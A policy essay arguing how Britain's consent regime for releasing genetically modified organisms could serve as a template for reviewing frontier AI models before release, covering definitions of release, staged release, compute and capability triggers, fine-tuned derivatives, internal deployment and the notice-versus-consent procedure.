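# The UK rules on releasing genetically modified organisms as a model for reviewing frontier AI before release

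## The UK rules on modified organisms and the case for copying them

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genes someone has altered by a method other than ordinary breeding. In Great Britain, a company or university that wants to release one into the environment, for example by planting a field trial of modified wheat, must first send the government an application with an assessment of what could go wrong and get a minister's consent. Ministers can also forbid a particular person to import, keep or sell particular organisms. These rules date from the early 1990s. No equivalent rules govern the release of an artificial intelligence model, however capable. Pressure for them is growing in Parliament, and the GMO rules are a natural place to look for a template.

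### Modified organisms and frontier models

Part VI of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* defines a GMO. An organism is any entity with many cells, one cell or none (such as a virus), except a human or a human embryo. It is genetically modified if someone has changed its genes by a process that does not occur naturally in mating or recombination, or if it inherited such genes "through any number of replications". The distant offspring of a modified plant are therefore also GMOs. Ministers can add techniques to the definition or remove them by regulation, so it can be updated as the science changes without a new Act.

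A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers let people use their models in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and users send requests over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change it, or switch it off. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

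The two definitions differ in a way that suggests a problem for the comparison. Whether an organism is a GMO depends on how it came about, which does not change, while whether a model is at the frontier depends on its rank among other models, and one that led the field in 2024 is now far behind. AI also has no obvious counterpart to artificial modification as a dividing line, since all modern AI models are trained and a rule covering every one of them would include spam filters. A legislator would have to draw the line by capability or training compute, and then keep moving it. British law already has a way to make such changes, since the GMO definition can be adjusted by regulation.

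### How Part VI came about

In the 1980s British scientists who planned to release a modified organism followed voluntary guidelines and notified a committee that advised the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent experts, thought this was not enough. Its 1989 report, *The Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms to the Environment*, said that some releases might do harm, though many would not, and that an organism that established itself in the wild could be impossible to recover. The Commission recommended a law requiring a licence for every release.

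The European Community reached much the same position within a year. Its directive of April 1990 obliged every member state to require notification, a risk assessment and consent before a deliberate release. Parliament passed the Environmental Protection Act that November, and Part VI put the scheme into British law, although the section that defines a GMO came fully into force only in February 1993. A second directive replaced the first in 2001 and added requirements, including monitoring of products after they reached the market. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Deliberate Release) Regulations 2002 implemented it in England, and Scotland and Wales had their own versions by the end of that year. The 2002 Regulations also rewrote the purpose of Part VI, which is now to ensure that "all appropriate measures are taken to avoid damage to the environment" from the escape or release of GMOs.

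An applicant describes the organism and the planned release and submits an environmental risk assessment, a structured account of the possible harm to health and the environment. The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), a panel of outside experts, examines the application and advises the Secretary of State, who then refuses consent or grants it, usually with conditions. Separately from any application, section 110 of the Act lets the Secretary of State serve a prohibition notice, an order that forbids a named person to import, acquire, release, market or keep particular GMOs.

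What stands out in this history is the timing. Parliament legislated before modified food had reached British shops and without waiting for an accident.

### Where the UK stands on frontier AI

The UK's approach to frontier AI today looks much like its approach to GMOs before 1989. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests whether models can do something dangerous, such as aid a cyberattack. Developers cooperate with these capability evaluations voluntarily. AISI is not a regulator, and the UK has no statute on frontier AI.

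The government once planned to go further. After the 2024 election, the new Labour ministers announced binding requirements for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Smakman and Davies, 2024, *New rules?*). That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The bill never came, and in September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still telling MPs in a letter that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without indicating which it preferred (Narayan, 2026). He sounded less open at his party's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

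Since then ministers have put international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed four "guardrails" that he hopes the G20 countries will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). None of the guardrails requires developers to get permission before a release. There is still no timetable for a domestic AI bill (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on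 AI regulation*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release, partly because he feared Britain would lose access to the newest ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the fullest official case for legislating. The committee published it on 18 November, five weeks after opening its inquiry with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four AI companies and AISI. The report, which the committee presents as the first in a series, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

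Part VI and the rules around it address most of the committee's concerns at least in part. The committee finds that developers need not produce safety evidence before release, that nobody independent has to verify their claims, and that no authority can restrict or halt deployment. GMO law covers these points through the environmental risk assessment, ACRE's scrutiny, and the minister's powers to refuse and prohibit releases. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, a concern the Royal Commission expressed in almost the same words. GMO law matches the committee's concerns less closely on access to models, incident reporting and the definition of harm. It gives inspectors powers of entry, requires consent holders to report new risks, and defines harm as "adverse effects as regards the health of humans or the environment", but sets no threshold for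 how much harm is acceptable. The committee's concern about models that a company uses internally before release corresponds to a separate body of law on the contained use of GMOs. A GMO-style regime would contribute little on the remaining concerns, liability and the protection of whistleblowers.

The committee observes in its summary that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI tests a model and thinks it dangerous but the developer disagrees, the developer may currently release it anyway. Under a consent system modelled on Part VI, the developer could not put the model on the market until it had persuaded the minister or changed the model.

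The committee does not ask for a GMO-style regime, though, and doubts that any single approach would be enough. It lists five that may be needed together: targeted legislation against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Prior consent would fall under targeted legislation.

### Earlier comparisons

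The closest thing to an argument for copying GMO law is Yusoff (2025), *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, which urges the Australian government to base its planned AI law less on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and more on Australia's own Gene Technology Act 2000. The Australian Act prohibits all "dealings" with a GMO, including making, breeding, supplying and possessing one, unless they fall into one of four classes (licensed, exempt, notifiable low-risk, and emergency). An independent official, the Gene Technology Regulator, assesses the risks and issues the licences. The Act covers any organism modified by gene technology, whatever its traits. Yusoff thinks this is the right approach to a technology with indeterminate risks, because the law applies even if nobody has identified a danger. Yusoff reads the EU's AI Act as leaving providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks largely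 by themselves.

Yusoff's argument is serious, but it applies only partly to frontier models. Yusoff is writing about AI in health, such as diagnostic tools or programs that predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Such a system has a stated use, and an assessor can ask how well and how safely it performs that use. A frontier model's uses are not limited in this way. The Australian scheme also excludes the benefits of a gene technology from every stage of its risk analysis, which Yusoff counts in its favour, as precaution. That exclusion would be hard to defend for general-purpose AI, because a regulator who could consider only the risks would have trouble justifying any consent at all. Even the Commons committee, which wants much tighter control, opens with OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the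 next decade.

Smakman and Davies, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, but not GMOs. They grant that "there is no perfect analogy for AI" and look for lessons rather than a template. One lesson is that voluntary schemes are no substitute for a regulator with real enforcement powers. They also observe that UK regimes developed over time in response to harm, and they want AI policy to move earlier than that. The omission of GMOs is a pity, because Part VI is a British example of what they recommend, a regime that Parliament built in anticipation of harm. Part VI also differs from medicines law in a way that suits a technology with open-ended uses, since an applicant for a GMO release has to address the risk of harm but does not have to prove that the product works.

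Andrew Grotto uses the same history as more of a warning in his essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", which is about public trust in a technology that most scientists thought safe. Yusoff's model is Australian, and Smakman and Davies chose other sectors, so neither work makes the case for Part VI itself, and that case has to be put together from its elements.

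### The argument from precedent

Stated in full, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. GMOs and frontier models share the features that justified reviewing GMOs before release. They are new, the harm they might do is uncertain, and their release may be irreversible.
2. The legal instruments, namely notification, consent, case-by-case assessment and prohibition, worked acceptably for GMOs.
3. Those instruments depend only on the shared features.
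4. So the instruments suit frontier AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the third is the most open to challenge because of the word "only". Each of the four instruments also depends on facts about organisms, or the people who develop them, that have nothing to do with novelty or uncertainty. Notification requires a developer within reach of the country's law, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the firms behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China. Consent requires officials or advisers who can tell a dangerous application from a safe one. Assessing each case separately is feasible when the cases are few and stay the same, as with a line of wheat, but developers keep updating hosted models. A prohibition notice binds only the person it names, so it is of limited use once thousands of strangers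 have copies of the model.

Whether the instruments "worked acceptably" for GMOs depends on the practical record and on what counts as success. An absence of accidents would be good evidence if people had released many organisms under the regime, but would show very little if the procedure had deterred most of them from applying. In that case, anyone who hopes to see AI widely used would also want to know what benefits had been given up for safety.

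The claim about shared features looks the safest of the three, and for open-weight models it is strong. Under the Act, the environment is damaged as soon as escaped or released GMOs capable of causing harm are present in it, even if no harm has yet occurred, and an organism counts as capable of harm if its descendants would be. These provisions are for a hazard that multiplies and is too dangerous to wait and observe. A published weights file fits that description rather well, perhaps better than most crops do, because people can copy it without limit and modify it into new versions. Hosted access fits it badly because the developer can withdraw the model within hours, provided nobody has stolen the weights, even though the model is just as new and its effects may be just as uncertain. This first premise could therefore hold for a model released as open weights but not for the same model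 offered through hosted access, and a statute that borrowed from Part VI would have to define "release" to make clear which it covered.

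## What counts as a release

Part VI of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* puts its heaviest duties on people who release or market organisms. It defines both activities in terms of "control", and the legal meanings of "release", "market" and "control" differ noticeably from the everyday ones. Those meanings would determine which uses of an AI model a statute copied from Part VI would cover.

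### Control, release, escape and marketing

Under section 107, a person controls an organism if they keep it contained with measures meant to limit its contact with people and the environment and to keep the risk of harm low. Owning the organism or being able to destroy it is not enough. A seed company that grows modified maize in an open field owns the plants and could plough them in tomorrow, but under the Act the maize is outside its control.

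A person releases an organism by deliberately causing or permitting it to leave containment and enter the environment, for example by planting modified wheat outdoors. An organism that gets out in any other way "escapes", as when a storm breaks a glasshouse and scatters modified seed. Neither happens while the organism is still under someone's control, so one laboratory can send modified mice to another without releasing them, provided the recipient keeps them contained.

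Marketing means making products that consist of or include GMOs available to other people, "whether or not for consideration", so giving them away counts. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which the 2002 Regulations implemented, exempts supply to people who will use the organisms only under stringent containment.

Different authorities oversee different kinds of work. Contained use, meaning work behind physical, chemical or biological barriers, falls mainly under the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, which ministers made under health and safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) administers them jointly with the Secretary of State in England and Wales and with the Scottish Ministers in Scotland. Part VI covers marketing and experimental releases such as field trials. The Department for Environment, Food and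 Rural Affairs is responsible for deliberate releases in England, and the Scottish and Welsh Governments are responsible in their countries, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*. The contained-use rules do not apply to a release or sale that needs Part VI consent, so the two regimes hardly overlap.

### Hosted access

An open-weight release easily fits these definitions. The developer deliberately lets the weights pass out of anyone's containment and makes them available to other people, so it both releases and markets the model.

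It is less clear whether hosted access counts as a release. Drug companies make insulin with modified bacteria that stay inside a fermenter. Growing the bacteria is contained use, and the purified insulin is not a GMO. A developer might argue that its model is in the same position, because the weights never leave its servers and customers receive only text. If a court accepted that argument, a statute copied word for word from Part VI would not require consent for ChatGPT.

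The comparison between a hosted model and insulin-producing bacteria is weaker than it looks, because people who buy insulin cannot instruct the bacteria to make something else. Users of a hosted model choose what it does for them, and a model working as an agent can send emails or run code on other people's systems. Securing the weights does little to limit this contact with the outside world. A regulator could argue just as strongly that the running model is outside the developer's control in the Act's sense, even if the developer could switch it off quickly.

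A drafter can avoid the dispute by defining release by who has access to the model rather than whether anyone contains it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows that several American legislators have done so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A federal bill of the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines it as releasing a system or providing access "outside the custody of the developer". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The definition would matter more under that act because it would determine when a developer needed approval.

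Part VI already uses similar wording in its definition of marketing. A UK statute could apply that definition to hosted models and keep "release" for weights that leave containment. The law could then treat release, which is irreversible, more strictly than marketing.

### Relaxing containment in stages

A modified crop normally moves from the laboratory to a glasshouse, then to a small field trial, then to larger ones, and finally to the market. Under the 2001 directive's "step by step" principle, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. The directive's preamble adds that nobody should market a GMO before satisfactory field testing in the ecosystems it could affect.

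The legal force of the step-by-step principle is less clear. *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (von Kries and Winter, 2011) points out that the principle appears only in the directive's preamble, and concludes that it guides how the directive is interpreted but is not a separate condition of consent. Austria, however, made it a binding condition in its own statute. China's rules require three rounds of field tests, each larger than the last, though von Kries and Winter think the standard for passing them is vague.

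The step-by-step principle organises the gathering of evidence about a single GMO over time. It is separate from case-by-case assessment, which stops an applicant from applying evidence about one GMO to another without scrutiny. An applicant cannot rely on the statement that nobody noticed any harm at an earlier stage, because perhaps nobody ran a test that would have revealed it. One weakness of the European scheme is that authorities cannot demand a test at one stage purely to inform the next, although they can refuse the next step if the evidence is missing.

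AI developers already choose to release some models in stages. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model intelligence while only selected users had access to it. A regulator could require staged release, starting with internal testing, then moving to selected customers, general hosted access and, for some models, open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes something similar for open-weight models, with more openness as developers demonstrate more safety. It also warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open models are safe. Von Kries and Winter reject the same inference for crops.

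The GMO principle does not quite fit the move to open weights, which differs from the earlier moves. Hosted access shows how people use the model while its safeguards are working, and the developer can go back a step if the evidence is bad. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data. Months of uneventful hosted use reveal little about how the model behaves without its safeguards. The regulator would need to require a test for the open-weights stage while the model is still hosted, for example by having the developer remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can then do. Von Kries and Winter found exactly this power missing, so an AI statute should grant it expressly.

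### Method and properties as triggers

Part VI applies to an organism because of how someone made it (a process trigger) rather than what it can do (a product trigger). The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Deliberate Release) Regulations 2002* list the techniques that make an organism a GMO, such as inserting recombinant DNA, injecting heritable material directly, or fusing cells in combinations that do not occur naturally. They exclude other techniques, including mutagenesis, in which breeders alter a plant's DNA at random with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants.

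Two plants that tolerate the same herbicide can therefore face different rules because one breeder inserted a gene and the other used radiation. This is the main complaint against process triggers, and a fair one, because a plant's traits affect the weeds and insects around it, while the method used to produce those traits does not. The United States has relied more on properties. Von Kries and Winter describe a system in which different existing laws apply to a modified seed depending on whether it may harm plants, kill insects or have other toxic effects.

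A process trigger has two advantages. Breeders know from the start whether the rules apply to them, and the rules cover organisms whose dangers nobody has foreseen, which Yusoff valued in the Australian Act. With a product trigger, someone has to know an organism's relevant properties before the review that is supposed to discover them. England moved part of the way towards a product trigger with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which created a separate, lighter regime for organisms whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding.

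AI rules can likewise use either training compute or capability as the trigger. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a compute threshold works like a process trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Capability thresholds are a kind of product trigger and appear mainly in developers' own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger security and deployment controls.

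The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and developers can estimate compute before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden would be light, since few companies can train a frontier model and those companies do so at most twice a year. Developers now bring out new models much more often, but the number of companies is still small. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a more principled argument, that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The same argument supports process triggers in GMO law.

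However, compute is a poor guide to danger, and a fixed threshold is both too broad and too narrow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, and some of those fall below the threshold.

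In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists ways other researchers have identified to stay under a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an already trained model, or spend more compute when the model is answering. Ansari illustrates the last of these with a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Regulators also cannot easily check the compute that developers report, because neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical means of verifying it.

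*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a model or system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Because this definition is relative, it updates as models improve, and ministers would have to revise it less often. But a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is still dangerous after its rivals overtake it. Under a purely relative test, a developer could wait a year and then publish the weights without review.

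An AI statute could combine the two kinds of trigger as the contained-use rules do. Under those rules, the technique decides whether the rules apply at all, and a risk assessment then sorts work with micro-organisms into four classes, which determine how much permission it needs. An AI statute could use compute to decide which developers must notify the authority and evaluate their models' capabilities, and the results to decide which models need consent. Ansari also treats compute thresholds as useful for a first screening but inadequate on their own. The authority would also need a power to review a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Section 108 of the 1990 Act contains a power of that kind, which allows the Secretary of State to direct a person to apply for consent. Ministers have brought other subsections into force, but apparently not that one.

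### Fine-tunes, distilled models and updates

The GMO definition includes a modified organism's descendants and any organism whose genes are "otherwise derived" from modified ones by replication. This is sensible for crops, because the hundredth generation of a modified maize line normally carries the same inserted gene as the first, so officials can learn a good deal about the hundredth by assessing the first. The 2002 Regulations also reduce the burden by exempting anyone who releases an approved product within the conditions on its use. For example, a farmer who sows approved seed within those conditions does not have to apply for consent.

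If copied literally, the rule would also cover every fine-tuned version of a covered model. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and many of these are adaptations of a few originals. Most are harmless, such as a model trained to write in a particular company's style. The exemption for approved products might not help, because fine-tuning changes the behaviour that the regulator approved. Considering each adaptation would take up nearly all of an authority's time.

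The descendants rule is worth keeping for exact copies. If a developer published weights without the required consent, the copies should remain unlawful however many people have passed them on. For altered versions, a "material change" test would work better, requiring a new review only if the alteration significantly affects the risk.

The GMO rules on contained use already include a test for when a change is significant. People who have notified HSE of their work must tell it immediately of any change that may significantly affect the risks. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* explains that a change is significant if it creates greater or different risks than the work originally notified and leads people to change how they work, for instance by strengthening containment. If the work stays in the same risk class, the change counts as an amendment and needs no new notification.

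For AI, the most likely material changes are new capabilities, weaker safeguards, and new access to tools or outside systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows this approach. Its examples of changes that may require an updated report include access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute (the computing a model uses when it answers). Kwon and Casper object that the developer decides what is material. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company could truthfully call each change minor.

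HSE's wording solves part of this problem by requiring the current work to be compared with the work as originally notified. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to compare its March model with the version the authority assessed in January, so a long series of small changes would count as one large change. The developer would still judge its own model, but a regulator could reduce its discretion by requiring the developer to repeat a fixed set of capability evaluations every few months and report the results.

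The test is much harder to apply to strangers who fine-tune published weights, since few of them would report themselves. Before an open-weight release, reviewers should therefore judge the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards and train it for harmful purposes.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, falls outside the descendants rule. The new model may acquire many of the old one's abilities, but it has its own weights and is not produced by replication. A lawyer could argue that it is "otherwise derived" from the old model, but that reading might also cover any model whose training data included text written by another model. It would be simpler to ask whether the distilled model itself crosses a capability threshold. A compute threshold might miss it, because distillation can produce a strong model with little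 compute.

The table applies the definitions in Part VI to eight cases, with two adjustments. Providing hosted access counts as marketing, and an altered model needs a new review only if the change is material.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer's own company | Contained use | Nobody outside has access. This assumes real barriers, and a model that can act freely on the internet may not be contained at all. |
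| Access for selected customers | Marketing | The developer makes the model available to other people, even if they are few and pay nothing. Outside testers working on sealed systems could come under the exception for supply under containment. |
| General hosted access | Marketing | Anyone can use the model, but the weights stay on the servers and the developer can withdraw it. |
| Open weights | Release and marketing | The developer deliberately gives up containment and makes the model available to everyone. |
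| Stolen weights | Escape, or neither | The developer did not permit the loss, so it is not a release. It is an escape only if the thief fails to contain the weights. |
| Fine-tuned derivative | New review only after a material change | A literal descendants rule would cover every fine-tune, including trivial ones. |
| Model trained on another's outputs | Not a descendant | Its weights do not come from the other model's. It needs review if it crosses a threshold itself. |
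| Routine update | New review only after a material change | A correction to the model's tone does not matter, but a series of updates may add up to something that does. |

Under the Act, an organism escapes only when it leaves the control of every person, so stolen AI weights would not count as escaped if the thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, guarded them carefully. The duty to report accidents under the contained-use rules has a similar limit, since an accident there involves an unintended release. The drafters had no reason to worry about this gap, because the theft of modified organisms rarely threatens national security. For AI the gap would be serious, and the law should require a developer to report any loss of exclusive possession of the weights, whatever the thief does with them.

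### Use inside the company

A review that begins at release misses whatever happens before it, which may be a great deal with AI. Kwon and Casper describe several ways internal use can be riskier than a public product. Companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers. An employee could deliberately use it to cause harm, or give it bad instructions by mistake. Companies also use their best models to help build the next ones, so a fault in an internal model could affect later public products.

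Existing and proposed laws cover internal use unevenly. The ban on non-compliant deployment in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would not apply to a model that never left its developer's custody. California and New York require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines that word. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Kwon and Casper think it mostly does, but note that European regulators receive the detailed reports on a model only when its developer places it on the market.

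Contained-use law is the better British precedent here because it covers the activity itself, whether or not anything is released. Before anyone uses premises for genetic modification for the first time, the person responsible must notify the authority. This addresses what Kwon and Casper call a circular problem in AI oversight, that regulators can demand information only from companies and about systems they already know of. New York's law requires large developers to register, but registration does not reveal which models they run internally, whereas a contained-use notification for work above the lowest class describes the work itself.

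The requirements then increase with the risk. Class 1 work, with no or negligible risk, needs no notification beyond the one for the premises, and HSE reports that a large proportion of contained use falls in this class. The first class 2 project at a site can begin 45 days after HSE acknowledges the notification, unless the authority objects. Class 3 and 4 work needs consent. The authority can impose conditions on any notified work, or stop it, at any time by written notice. It can also accept one notification for a connected programme of work, so under similar rules a company that runs a continuous programme of AI research could avoid notifying every experiment.

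The precedent's idea of a barrier fits AI less well. HSE's four classes correspond to four levels of containment for microbiology laboratories, and a virus is just as useful to a researcher inside a sealed cabinet. Much of an internal AI model's value comes from its access to the company's code and computers, so every barrier makes the model less useful and gives the company a reason to remove it. AI also has no agreed set of containment levels, although the capability thresholds in the developers' own policies could serve as a first version. A regulator would probably have to specify what a model of a given capability may do, such as whether it may start a training run without a person's approval.

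It would also have to decide what a notification should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report an internal model's capabilities, how they use it, the safety measures around it and who is responsible for decisions about it. They intend the list partly for the confidential reports that California and New York already require, and it would work equally well as the outline of a British form.

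## Giving notice and getting permission

A developer that sends such a form has given notice. The *Environmental Protection Act 1990* covers whether it must then wait for an answer in a separate section. Discussions of AI policy often treat notice and permission as the same thing, so a proposal that developers should "notify" a regulator before release can mean anything from sending an email to obtaining a licence.

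### Sections 108 and 111

Section 108 of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* requires anyone who plans to import, acquire, release or market a GMO to first assess the risk of damage to the environment. In cases that ministers specify by regulation, the person must also give the Secretary of State notice. The regulations can set a minimum waiting period after notice is given, but once it has passed the person may go ahead. Section 111 forbids the same four activities, again in specified cases, unless the Secretary of State has consented.

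If officials do nothing, a release goes ahead under section 108 but not under section 111. The minister can stop a release after notice only by forming the opinion that it would involve a risk of damage, which is the test for a prohibition notice, but can hold one up under section 111 just by remaining unpersuaded. An authority with too few staff will therefore let releases through under a notice system and delay them under a consent system.

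As written, the two sections do not overlap, because section 108(2) frees anyone who needs a consent from the duties to assess and notify. But those duties are only partly in force. The *Environmental Protection Act 1990 (Commencement No. 7) Order 1991* brought in the duty to give notice, along with the power to make regulations about it. The *Environmental Protection Act 1990 (Commencement No. 12) Order 1992* added the duty to assess risks, but only for imports and acquisitions. The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Risk Assessment) (Records and Exemptions) Regulations 1996* then exempted importers from that duty for micro-organisms and approved products, and for all risks to human health.

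Several other parts of section 108 appear never to have come into force. The absence of subsection (2) has mattered little, since ministers choose by regulation which cases need notice and which need consent. The absence of subsections (6) and (8) is more serious. Subsection (6) would let the minister demand more information from someone who has given notice, and subsection (8) would let the minister direct a person to apply for consent. Without them, a minister who receives a worrying notice can request more information but cannot require it under section 108, and the main legal option left is to prohibit the release.

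EU law blurs the distinction between giving notice and getting permission by using "notification" for both. Under the 2001 directive, a "notification" is the submission of the required information, but the "notifier" may begin the release only with the authority's written consent. The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Deliberate Release) Regulations 2002* retain some of this usage by counting a notification under an EU simplified procedure for crops as an "application for consent". The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to notify, but in the ordinary sense of the word, so they do not have to wait for a reply.

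### Applying to release an organism

The 2002 Regulations require consent for every deliberate release, with a few exemptions. They originally listed 41 items of information for an application about a plant, including the qualifications of the scientists in charge, the DNA they had inserted, the number of plants and the emergency plan. Since 2019 applicants have had to supply only the items needed for their environmental risk assessment. They attach that assessment, a summary, and the results of any of their earlier releases of the same organism.

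Two rules reduce duplication, and both would suit AI. Applicants can use data from someone else's application if that person agrees in writing, which would help a company that builds on another developer's model. One application can also cover several releases of the same organism if they have the same purpose and fall within a defined period.

Within 10 days of sending the application, the applicant must advertise in a national newspaper chosen by the Secretary of State, stating who will release what, where, when and why. The applicant also writes to the local and parish councils, the landowner and several environmental bodies. Within 12 days of receiving the application, the Secretary of State places its main particulars on a public register. Within 12 days of the decision, the Secretary of State adds a summary of ACRE's advice, including the conditions it recommended or its reasons for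 advising refusal, so anyone can check whether the decision followed that advice.

Commercial confidentiality justifies withholding only some information. The 2002 Regulations, as made, put the location, intended use, risk assessment, and monitoring and emergency plans on the register even if they are commercially confidential. The register for contained use discloses less. According to HSE's *The Public Register*, it leaves out full risk assessments, and officials have removed a limited number of entries for national security reasons.

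The contained-use register is the better precedent for frontier models. An attacker might learn from a full account of a model's performance on cyberattack tests which model to use and what to ask it, whereas few people could do harm with the risk assessment for a wheat trial. A public register could state the conclusions while officials kept the details confidential. The 12-day deadline would also be awkward, because an entry that gave the intended release date would reveal an unannounced product to competitors.

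While the register is open for comment, officials examine the application and take ACRE's advice. The Secretary of State also needs HSE's agreement on the protection of human health. Under the 2002 Regulations, the public has at least 60 days from the date of receipt to comment, and the Secretary of State may not decide before then. The Secretary of State must consider comments about the risk of damage to the environment, but not other objections, such as that nobody needs modified wheat.

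Public comment would probably be less useful for AI than for genetically modified organisms. A farmer beside a trial site may know which wild relatives of the crop grow in the hedge, and a plant scientist can judge the inserted gene from its description. Hardly anyone outside the company can say much about an unreleased model without using it. Giving a few independent testers access to the model would produce better evidence than inviting the public to comment on a summary.

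### The 90-day limit

The 2002 Regulations give the Secretary of State 90 days, beginning with the day of receipt, to tell the applicant the decision. Two things can lengthen this:

- If the Secretary of State asks in writing for further information, the clock stops on the day of the request and restarts when the answer arrives. The request must give reasons. If the applicant misses the deadline it sets, the Secretary of State may refuse to proceed.
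- Time spent considering public comments does not count, up to a maximum of 30 days.

The first of these has no cap, so the limit controls how long officials take but is a poor guide to how long the applicant waits. If officials miss the deadline, the applicant still has no consent, so section 111 continues to forbid the release and the applicant must keep waiting or go to court.

In December 2025 Defra and one of its agencies, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, applied to release modified forms of two viruses, herpes virus of turkeys and avian influenza virus, for veterinary research. A Defra minister signed the *Consent to release genetically modified organisms* (2026), so the department decided its own application. The consent holder must carry out the work as the application describes, report operational changes at least a week before making them, and report any unexpected adverse effect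 within 72 hours of discovering it. A fuller report is due within three months of the last dose. The Act's general conditions also apply.

These conditions would carry over to a hosted model with little rewording. The application is dated 23 December and the consent 17 February, 56 days later, which seems too soon to allow for the 60-day comment period. The consent contains no explanation for this.

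The Act also lets the Secretary of State vary or revoke a consent at any time, but the 2002 Regulations, as made, allow this only with the holder's agreement or new information that affects the risk assessment. That limit looks too strict for hosted models. Officials might change their view of a model because its safeguards had got worse or because they had reread the old evidence, and only the worse safeguards would clearly count as new information.

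### Marketing

An application to market a GMO must also propose conditions of use, labelling, packaging, a monitoring plan and a consent period of no more than ten years. Under the current 2002 Regulations, the Secretary of State has 90 days to refuse the application with reasons or issue a favourable assessment report. The public then has 30 days to comment on a favourable report before consent can be given.

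Before Brexit, the report went to the European Commission and the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If they could not settle an objection, the decision moved to the European level. England, Scotland and Wales now give separate approvals. The government's list of applications, *Genetically Modified Organisms*, shows that Lallemand UK Limited applied in 2026 to market one organism under three reference numbers, one for each nation. Separate approvals would make little sense to an AI developer whose website anyone in Britain can open, so an AI statute should provide for a single decision.

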